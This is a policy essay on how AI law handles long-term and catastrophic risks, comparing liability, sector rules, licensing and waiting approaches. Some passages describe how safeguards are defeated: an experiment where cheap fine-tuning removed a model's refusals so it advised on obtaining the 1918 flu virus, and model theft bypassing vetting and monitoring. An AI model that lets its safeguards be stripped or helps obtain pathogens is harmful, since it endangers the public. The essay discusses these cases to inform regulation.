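# Governing long-term risks from AI when regulation addresses only short-term, case-by-case harms

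## How AI law is organised and what counts as a long-term risk

Most of the law that governs artificial intelligence (AI) either predates the technology or covers only one use of it. A lender that scores applicants by algorithm must follow credit law, a hospital must follow medical law, and a carmaker must follow road-safety law. Courts hear disputes in all three areas after someone has been harmed. This is case-by-case regulation, which acts on one product, use or harm at a time. It is poorly suited to long-term risks from AI. The term "long-term risks" covers possible harms that are far off, harms that are very large and irreversible, and harms that build up slowly, though writers often mean only one of these. Lawyers, economists, AI researchers and legislators disagree about what governments should do about these risks, especially in the European Union and the United States.

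A lending case shows that existing law can deal well with AI harms to identifiable people, without a new AI statute. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that the company's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's school, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that falls harder on one group. Under the settlement the lender must drop the variable, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the office. The victims could be identified because the lender had the names of everyone who had applied for a loan.

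Even this easy case is less secure than it was. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a final rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for race or sex, as Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* explains. Two nonprofits and two companies that analyse lending data have sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reported a further suit on 29 October, from the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. The Earnest case rested on both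 state and federal law, so a state could probably still bring a similar one.

A general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, gives regulators and courts no such basis for acting. When Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it added safeguards as a precaution. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year for similar reasons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts. It was unclear which agency should have acted on Claude Opus 4, because it did not fall into a regulated category such as loans, drugs or cars. No one could sue because no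 one had been harmed, and a lawsuit after an attack would come too late to prevent the deaths.

### Three ways the law reaches AI

Under liability law, someone who suffers harm can sue whoever caused it, and a court may order compensation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) mentions dozens of lawsuits that link suicides and psychotic breakdowns to AI assistance, each prompted by what happened to a particular person. Lawyers call liability rules ex post, because they apply after harm occurs. Ex ante rules, such as licences, tests and audits, apply before it. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

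One attraction of liability is that nobody has to predict the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated lists of risks miss those that emerge only once people use a system, and a court can deal with unforeseen harms when they occur. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers tort law, the law of civil wrongs, reasonably well suited to the harms that people and firms will cause with AI products. But it considers tort law weakest at governing the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

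A sector regulator can act on AI when it is put to a use the regulator already oversees. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, issued guidance on recruitment software under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act already applied to employers, so the commission did not need a theory of AI. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) lists some of the guidance's examples: chatbots that reject anyone with a gap in employment, tools that measure productivity in keystrokes per minute, and games that a blind applicant cannot play. An employer broke the law if such tools screened out people who could have done the essential work with reasonable accommodation.

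Sector-specific rules suit a system with one job. The developer of a credit-scoring model can hold back some past loans from training, then check the model's predictions against whether those borrowers repaid, and an outside auditor can repeat the test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models are harder to test this way. The same model can draft a contract, write a children's story or debug software, and each use has different risks. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it, which are poor predictors of any specific harm. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to cover many uses in little depth.

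Wang and colleagues conclude that regulation should target uses and impacts, along with other points in the chain of events that leads to harm. That seems right when someone uses AI to write a children's story, but when someone uses it to make a weapon, regulators must rely almost entirely on the other points in the chain, because the use is already a crime and the user will not report it.

Risk regulation applies across sectors to systems that fall into a given risk category. The EU AI Act, for instance, places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. These duties apply even if no one has been injured. Kaminski sorts the tools of risk regulation into precautionary ones (bans, licences, supervised trials), assessment and mitigation, and measures that follow a product after release, such as monitoring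 or a revocable licence. Lawmakers used risk regulation before they applied it to AI. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, in effect banned any food additive that research had shown might cause cancer.

Much depends on how legislators define systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, because less capable models can also cause widespread harm. Its concerns include large-scale discrimination and the systematic production of false information. Kaminski has broader reservations about risk regulation, which usually assumes that people will adopt the technology and that the task is to fix it, deals poorly with harms that are hard to measure, and typically doesn't compensate people who are harmed.

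Real cases mix the forms. Massachusetts pursued Earnest after the fact, through an official with general consumer protection powers, but the outcome imposed ongoing duties on Earnest that closely resemble risk regulation.

### What "long-term" means

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "long-term" for at least four things: more advanced AI systems, impacts further in the future, greater uncertainty, and more extreme impacts. This ambiguity can lead people to confuse how soon a risk will arrive with how much is at stake. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument, which was about the stakes, did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon.

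For the law, three meanings need separating.

A risk is distant in time if any harm from it would be years or decades away, whether that harm is large or small. For example, a faulty household robot that no one will sell until 2040 is a distant risk, but it would injure its owners one at a time.

A risk may be rare but extreme, meaning that it is improbable in any given year but catastrophic or irreversible if it happens. Such a risk can already exist today. Anthropic's concern about Claude Opus 4, for example, was about a model it was releasing to customers, so if the danger was real, it was a present one. People who classify mass-casualty risks as future problems and biased lending as a current one are confusing how severe a harm is with how far off it is.

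A risk can also accumulate slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the "decisive" route, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, typically caused by a system far more capable than people. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs interact over time and weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes a collapse. Several existing laws already address these familiar early harms individually, but they can miss the cumulative harm from many effects that are each too small to trigger a legal response.

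Kasirzadeh presents the accumulative route as a hypothesis. Its weak point for legislators is that it relies on a critical threshold past which society cannot recover. A statute would need some such threshold, but the paper discusses only how one might be set and leaves the evaluation of particular values to others. Slow harms can also stop well short of collapse. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality permanently or change what people expect of privacy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which concerns incremental routes to existential risk, cites Bostrom's 2002 observation that even a drawn-out decline could have important policy implications now, because near-term choices may determine whether it happens.

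### Where case-by-case law runs out

A lawsuit requires an injured person. A distant harm has not injured anyone yet, and an extreme one may not do so until the disaster happens. Courts have often required harm to be "vested", meaning that it has already occurred, and Kaminski cites the view that this requirement explains why many courts have dismissed suits over data breaches. Cumulative harm raises a different difficulty because everyone bears a little of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed to investors. Disclosures covered fewer than half of the incidents involving discrimination or privacy, and almost none of those that damaged social systems. A likely explanation is that harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim, so it costs the company little. This is unproved, since the study did not measure those costs.

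The plaintiff must also show who caused the injury. This can be difficult because AI systems are often opaque, and even their programmers may not foresee what they do. Several firms may also have contributed to one product. Wang and colleagues note that a company can adapt a general-purpose model without knowing how the original developer built it, and that the developer may not know about the adaptation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* reports that the European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, partly because victims find it hard to gather evidence. A companion directive on AI liability never passed. Such reforms help a person with one injury and one suspect product, but they do little when a harm has many small contributors.

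Agencies have a similar problem because each sees only part of the harm. When a hiring tool discriminates, the employer answers to the employment commission, and the tool's developer may answer to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices credit profiling and false claims about products. If the same general-purpose model is used in lending, medicine, schools and policing, a dozen regulators may each find a tolerable amount of harm in their own field, and nobody is responsible for assessing the total.

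The last obstacle is that a firm with too few assets to compensate its victims in full, which economists call judgment-proof, takes too little care. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can pay at most $20 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $20 million, so it has reason to spend about a fiftieth of what the danger would justify. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats roughly $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part, and describes existential risks as plainly uninsurable on commercial terms. A government could back developers financially, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. That paper also discusses Weil's proposal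 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that correlate with uninsurable ones, so that developers have to account for the larger risk in advance. But such warning accidents might be hard to find.

Shavell's (1983) economic analysis, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four general considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The limit on what a party could pay is a strong reason to use regulation for mass-casualty attacks carried out with the help of an AI model. For cumulative harm, the strong reason for regulation is that the party at fault might escape a lawsuit. In both cases, developers understand their models better than governments do, which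 favours liability. Much of the disagreement over AI law is about how much weight to give that difference in knowledge.

### When to act

The pacing problem, which Kaminski calls "much-hyped", is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws meant to govern it. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, is that a technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Faster legislation would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators acting early would still not know the technology's effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive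 data.

People hold four views on how the law should respond to these difficulties. Supporters of anticipatory rules want to place duties on developers before any large-scale harm occurs, because compensation afterwards may be worthless. Those who would rely on existing law and wait think that courts and agencies can handle most of what AI does, and that early rules will target the wrong dangers. Others would regulate the uses that hurt people now and strengthen society's ability to absorb shocks from any source. Advocates of adaptive rules would write triggers, review dates or expiry dates into the law so that it can change. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about questions that evidence can inform: whether the laws in force at the end of 2026 still miss these risks, whether law must lag behind a fast-moving technology, and what the benefits and drawbacks of precaution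 are.

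## The case for rules that anticipate large-scale harm

Supporters of anticipatory rules argue that companies building AI will spend too little on safety unless the law requires more, because they gain by moving quickly and bear only part of the harm their systems cause. The legal scholar Noam Kolt set out this argument in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), written while the European Union and the United States were still drafting their first AI laws. "Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for an event that has extreme effects, is hard to predict and looks easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples include the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

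### Why companies underinvest in safety

Competition is part of the problem, because a company that holds a model back for more testing can lose money and standing to a rival that doesn't. Kolt warns that the firms most willing to take risks may come to lead the field. When Kolt was writing, only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference were about safety.

Anthropic has since behaved as Kolt's argument predicts. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 replaced that promise with more flexible responses. According to the policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*,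 if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company has an interest in blaming its rivals.

The rest of the problem is that the harm falls on other people. Kolt's example is a tool that writes computer code. Researchers have found that such a tool is more likely to produce buggy code when the programmer's own code contains bugs. The programmer suffers somewhat, but the people who later use the finished software suffer most, and they may never have heard of the tool. They would face the usual obstacles to a lawsuit, since the tool's developer could blame the programmer for not checking the code, and each loss may be too small to justify suing. Kolt compares this harm to carbon emissions. Customers can't easily correct it by paying more for safer tools, because programmers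 often can't judge how secure the generated code is.

Markets do supply some safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that developers have commercial reasons to train models on human ratings, because this makes them more helpful and less likely to insult people. But markets supply too little of the protection that customers don't notice, such as safeguards against an attack on strangers.

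### Three gaps in the drafts of 2023

Kolt thought that the laws then in preparation would not make up this shortfall, because they dealt mainly with immediate risks to individuals.

One gap concerned general-purpose systems. A flaw in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it, much as a single vulnerability in a common software framework exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers in 2017. The main US proposals and the EU's first draft did not mention such systems. A later EU draft excused any provider whose instructions told customers to avoid high-risk uses. If a customer substantially modified the system, responsibility passed to the customer, who usually had far fewer resources to test it.

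Another gap was proliferation and misuse. Anyone who obtains a model can copy it, and researchers had adapted a drug-discovery model to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. US regulators control who may handle nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and commercial aircraft, but the draft EU AI Act mentioned malicious use only twice in 85 articles. It also exempted systems developed for scientific research, although criminals can misuse these as easily as commercial ones.

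Kolt also found little protection for social and political institutions. An algorithm that maximises clicks can do so by making its users more predictable, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. This can make politics more polarised without harming any single user much. The EU draft grew out of product-safety law, which protects individual consumers, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also addressed individuals, listing protections that "you" should have.

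Lawmakers have since written rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The early rules mostly required transparency and reporting, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes.

### Five principles for regulators

Kolt proposed five principles for better laws. The first is that regulation should aim to anticipate and prevent large-scale harm. Prevention avoids harms that no payment could compensate for, can cost less than repair, and preserves choices that a disaster would remove. A regulator following this principle would spend much of its effort gathering information. It could test leading models, require developers to audit their own systems and report the results, and protect or reward engineers who disclose dangers. It would then update its rules based on what it learned, for instance by regularly reviewing the EU's list of high-risk uses.

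Because anticipation will sometimes fail, Kolt's second principle is to use a portfolio of measures whose failures are uncorrelated. Cloud-computing providers could vet their customers, taxes or subsidies could push developers to invest in safety, and developers could limit how users access or modify a finished model. Kolt also favors having several regulators. One option is a "regulatory market", in which private auditors compete to meet goals that the government sets.

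An example shows why it matters that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a terrorist wants a model's help with a weapon and faces three safeguards: the developer vets its users, the model refuses dangerous requests, and monitors flag suspicious conversations. Each safeguard fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

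Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three at once. Theft of the model could be such a cause, since a thief with a private copy avoids vetting and monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but 2 percentage points of that now come from the shared cause. The chance that all three fail is 0.02 + 0.98 × *q*³, where *q*, about 0.082, is the chance that a safeguard fails when the shared cause is absent. This is about 2%, or twenty times the earlier figure. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness would barely lower it, because the shared cause alone contributes 2%.

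| Safeguards, each failing 1 time in 10 | All fail if failures are independent | All fail if a fifth of failures share a cause | All fail if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe. The three techniques that were easiest to add to current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it implies that a mediocre safeguard with different weaknesses from the others can add more protection than a good one that shares theirs. The same applies to laws. If a licensing agency, an auditor and an insurer all rely on the developer's own test results, one mistake in the tests can make all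 three fail.

Kolt's third principle, scalability, can conflict with this need for independence. Rules have to keep working when AI systems make far more decisions than people can check. Both the EU draft and the White House's Blueprint relied heavily on human oversight, which Kolt considers too expensive at scale. Human oversight could also make AI professional services too expensive for people who can't afford a human professional. Kolt would invest instead in automated audits, in which AI helps to oversee AI. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines software projects where AI models write, defend and test the code, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. An AI auditor may therefore miss the audited system's errors because it tends to make the same ones.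 Regulators could require auditors to use unrelated models and have people recheck a sample, though this would reduce the savings.

The fourth principle is to experiment with regulation and measure the results. Kolt imagines a scheme that pays people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems. The regulator first compares the reports it receives with those from ordinary incident reporting. It then randomly assigns participants to groups with different rewards, to learn which rewards bring in the most useful information. Finally, it plants flaws in several high-risk systems to see whether anyone finds them. This would be a much better test than most regulations face. But it would reveal less about catastrophes that nobody has imagined, since the regulator can plant only flaws it already understands.

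Finally, Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to worst cases. Standard analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, but nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Kolt recommends maximin for such situations, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose that light regulation could lead to great wealth or mass death, and strict regulation to moderate wealth or stagnation. Maximin favours strict regulation because stagnation is better than mass death, however likely great wealth may be. Kolt draws on the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks maximin is generally a poor guide to policy but vital in some cases of this kind. Kolt prefers maximin to a precautionary principle that puts safety above everything else, partly because strict rules could delay tools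 that make AI safer.

### Licences and the power to halt

Kolt offered a roadmap rather than a full regulatory scheme. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin make the more definite proposal that regulators should approve AI systems before companies develop them or apply them in new settings. They use "systemic" to mean that the law should govern AI as a technology, from design and training onwards, as well as its uses.

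Proponents of rules that anticipate large-scale harm give four reasons for them. First, many dangers are inherent in the technology. For example, a system that can infer personal details from metadata threatens privacy wherever it operates. Second, passing a separate law for each danger would be slow and would leave gaps. Third, people can use a general-purpose system in ways its developer never intended. Fourth, legislators will fail to foresee some harms, which a review of the whole system might catch.

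Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that shows how easily users can defeat a developer's intentions. Researchers asked a model from Meta, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but after the researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that getting instructions is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But the people most likely to misuse a downloaded model are the least likely to obey rules about its use, which is a good argument for acting before release.

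Things can also go wrong during training. At OpenAI, a coding error once reversed the sign of a model's reward, so the model learned to produce what its human raters liked least. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think such an error should count as a major accident, though a regulator that oversees only how AI is used would have had no reason to look at it.

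*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in 2024. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit those systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt development or deployment if worrying capabilities appeared. Some requirements would tighten automatically as capabilities grew. Developers would have to secure their models against hackers working for states. Because governments would need far more money and expertise than almost any existing plan provided, Bengio and colleagues urged them to start building that capacity at once. They also called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

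The most important proposal for the law from Bengio and colleagues is to put the burden of proof on the developer. They propose this because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, since the model may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. The developer would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do something similar. Regulators would set the limits, have independent experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims turned out to be false.

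*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that state capacity is less of an obstacle. Because only a few firms build frontier systems, the law can follow their work without a massive expansion of government in the near term. That seems right about finding the firms and obtaining their documents, but officials who judge a safety case also need to know enough to notice what is missing from it.

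Governments have since met some of these demands, though not always in the intended form. California, New York and the EU now have rules that draw on companies' own safety frameworks. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, as Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

The usual objection to licences is that they delay benefits, perhaps including protection against other disasters. Arbel and colleagues reply that a government could relax its rules if, say, an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic threatened humanity. Critics could answer, as they recognise, that years of slower research would leave too little time to develop a defence. But they think a marginal gain in readiness for such uncertain threats does not justify having no regulation at all. This defeats the argument for no regulation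 but leaves open how strict the licences should be.

### Policy baggage

Licences, audits and safety cases are all forms of risk regulation, and Kaminski argues that risk regulation brings "policy baggage", or problems familiar from fields such as environmental and food law. One is that regulators tend to focus on harms they can measure and may ignore those they can't. Setting an acceptable level for a toxic chemical is easier than deciding whether an AI system is fair. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not calculate their probability. This example should trouble supporters of anticipatory rules, since the neglected danger was catastrophic.

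Numbers can also hide political choices. US regulators estimating the danger of carcinogens to people from animal experiments used a factor of one hundred, which they based more on intuition than on science. Another legal scholar, Wendy Wagner, calls it a "science charade" when experts make a policy decision that looks technical, so the public has little chance to contest it. Kaminski saw the same danger in the draft EU AI Act, which left contested questions to private standards bodies. A licensing agency would face it too, because someone would have to decide how small a chance of mass death is acceptable, and no test of a model can determine that.

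Risk regulation can leave injured people without compensation and even block their lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices displaced patients' claims under state law. This deprived patients of a remedy and regulators of information from lawsuits about how products fail in practice. Regulators can try to make up for this by revising their rules regularly, but Kaminski warns that the regulated industry may capture the process.

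A legislature can fix the problem of remedies fairly easily by stating that a licence is no defence against a lawsuit. Bengio and colleagues wanted liability alongside safety cases, and Arbel and colleagues supported litigation as well as licensing. The preference for measurable harms is harder to fix. Testers can check whether a model gives useful advice about a virus, but they have no comparable test for the loss of trust in elections. Anticipatory laws may therefore do much more about misuse than about harm to institutions, though Kolt wanted them to address both.

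Kaminski describes one form of risk regulation that depends less on measurement. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must publish an assessment of a project's effects before it begins, so that the public can debate them. Critics complain that an agency can disclose serious harm and go ahead anyway. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a shorter version of Kaminski's argument, grants that risk regulation in many ways seems to fit AI, whose harms tend to be widespread and hard to trace to a cause.

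### Risks that nobody has listed

A regulator can't write a rule against a danger that no one has thought of. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) points out that powerful new systems make it uncertain what the effects will be, as well as how likely they are. A list of risks deals only with the likelihoods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists systematically identifying unprecedented events as an unsolved problem in the field. Existing tests offer little help, since only two of the roughly 210 safety benchmarks covered in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) addressed entirely unforeseen behaviour.

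Some of this ignorance comes from a lack of effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because it described no process, internal or with outside experts, for open-ended testing before release. The law could require such testing without naming the dangers to look for.

Arbel and colleagues answer that regulators who review whole systems don't need to predict every harm. This is only partly convincing, because reviewers still have to decide what to look for. Their answer is more convincing for measures that are useful whatever goes wrong, such as incident reports, secure storage of models, and the ability to withdraw a model quickly.

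Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators should act on incomplete evidence when harm can spread from one system to another. If a flaw in an automated trading tool doubled the number of affected firms every week, waiting four weeks for a full study would multiply that number by sixteen, while four weeks of extra safeguards would cost only about four times as much as one week. Early action can therefore be worth its cost even when the evidence is poor. But the argument depends on the harm growing this way and on someone noticing the early signs, so it supports rapid intervention in connected financial or power systems better than it supports restrictions on a model whose only feared harm is a single sudden attack.

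Kolt and colleagues also criticise the EU AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the worst failures of complex systems may be neither. They see advantages in open-ended standards that let regulators respond to new information without specifying in advance what it must be.

Officials can use such discretion badly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* condemned the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 as arbitrary, and suggested that it had more to do with a feud over the military use of Claude than with alarm about the model. That is a guess about motives, but Axios' *AI+ Government* also described federal policy at the time as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the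 administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to have that power, but they wanted them to set risk thresholds and codify good practice as well, which would have given the company some way of knowing what it had to prove.

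## The case for relying on existing law and waiting

Some lawyers would rather have almost no special law for AI, partly because they distrust officials' discretion. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators should seldom write laws specifically for a new technology. Courts already have general rules on negligence, fraud, defamation, property and contract that apply whatever tool a wrongdoer used. Dickinson thinks technology-specific laws usually rest on too little knowledge, come to serve the largest companies, give officials too much choice about whom to pursue, and stay in force after the technology has changed.

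### Old rules and new machines

Existing defamation law can cover false statements by chatbots because, as Dickinson points out, it has never required a human author. ChatGPT, for example, once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. The law requires only that someone published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, and carelessness with a machine counts as fault. In 1983, a Georgia court heard a libel claim over a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". By the same reasoning, an AI company is liable if it designed its model badly, or if it learned of a falsehood and kept publishing it when it could have corrected it.

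Fault can be harder to establish for physical injuries. The victim of a self-driving car crash can sue the manufacturer under product liability law if a design flaw caused it, or sue for negligence if a careless driver did. But a car may also swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to trace the error to a particular decision. Dickinson admits that the usual ways of finding fault work less well here, and lists several old doctrines that could help. One is *res ipsa loquitur*, under which a court presumes carelessness if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. Owners of Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated could proceed with their case even though their expert could not identify the exact software bug. Courts could also impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of fault, or change nothing and leave the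 loss to the victim's own insurance. Dickinson does not choose among these options.

*The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applied similar reasoning to the 444 AI bills then pending in US states. Rinehart wanted states to fill gaps in their consumer protection and discrimination laws instead, with Massachusetts as the model, because its attorney general had announced that those laws covered AI. Five months after the paper, the state reached its settlement with Earnest, which is good evidence that Rinehart's approach works for lending. The federal retreat from disparate impact in 2026 is evidence against the approach, because it shows that officials can narrow existing laws as well as misuse new ones.

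Dickinson also argues from history, and the elevator is the most useful case. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in front of a New York crowd and had an assistant cut the rope to show that the safety brake worked. Even so, a department store that installed a passenger elevator in 1857 had to remove it because shoppers would not get in. Courts handled the accidents that followed with ordinary negligence law. Builders and owners had to take reasonable care, and following industry custom did not automatically excuse them. Legislators wrote more specific rules. A Minnesota law of 1901 required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York later barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning.

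Some of the history of elevator law is also awkward for Dickinson's argument. In 1895 a Wisconsin court threw out a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it, and American courts did not develop strict product liability until the mid-twentieth century. Some early statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible. Courts could take decades to improve the law because each elevator accident killed few people and judges could apply what they learned to the next case. They could not learn this way from a single disaster that killed millions of people.

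### Why new statutes go wrong

Dickinson's deepest objection to new statutes comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and software, how local roads and weather affect driving, and how much risk people in different towns will accept. More data would not solve this, because people often discover their preferences only when they have to choose. Dickinson adds that scientists have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so legislators can hardly expect to know the right rules for AI.

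This is a strong argument against detailed rules for products that trade safety against convenience. It is weaker against rules for mass-casualty risks, since legislators do not need to survey local preferences to know that people want to prevent an engineered epidemic. The knowledge they lack is mostly technical, and a law can require the few developers who hold much of it to share it.

Sharing can also lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators who depend on an industry for information end up serving it. A large company can gain a great deal from favourable wording in a bill, while each voter has little reason to read it. Dickinson gives the example of the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which legislators rushed through to avoid a stricter ballot measure. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The largest companies could more easily afford to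 comply than their smaller competitors. Capture weakened the law, but Dickinson concedes that the Act still gave users meaningful new rights.

Legislators try to spare small companies by applying frontier-model laws only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that many more models than legislators intended will soon cross such thresholds. They also argue that statutes are "sticky", because companies build their business around a rule and then resist its repeal. Dickinson calls the general hardening of law "ossification".

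The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows what can happen when a law stays in force after the conditions it was written for have changed. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish skilled criminals who broke into government computers. It banned entering a computer without authorisation or "exceeding" authorised access. Amendments in the 1990s allowed private lawsuits and extended the Act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean almost every device on the internet. An employee who checked personal email at work against company policy was arguably a federal criminal. Companies used the Act in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could choose among a huge number of possible offenders.

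The Supreme Court narrowed the Act only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had permission to use a licence-plate database for some purposes, but had searched it for personal reasons, which was not allowed. The Court held, six to three, that the Act covers people who obtain information they have no right to see, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see.

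The Act's main fault was vagueness, though Dickinson treats it as a warning against laws for new technologies. Elsewhere, Dickinson prefers broad standards, such as reasonable care, to precise rules because courts can adapt standards as facts change. But the Act's broad wording gave prosecutors a lot of discretion, and courts disagreed for decades about what it meant. A narrow definition of hacking might have become outdated faster but done less damage.

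### Permission and timing

If legislators usually get new technology wrong, they might do better to wait until it has caused harm. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, calls this approach permissionless innovation. As Dickinson describes it, anyone may try a new idea, and the state may restrict it only with clear evidence of harm. This puts the burden of proof on the state, whereas Bengio and colleagues would put it on developers. Thierer's main reason is that a ban also blocks inventions nobody has imagined yet. No one can lobby for those inventions, while the dangers of a new technology are easy to picture.

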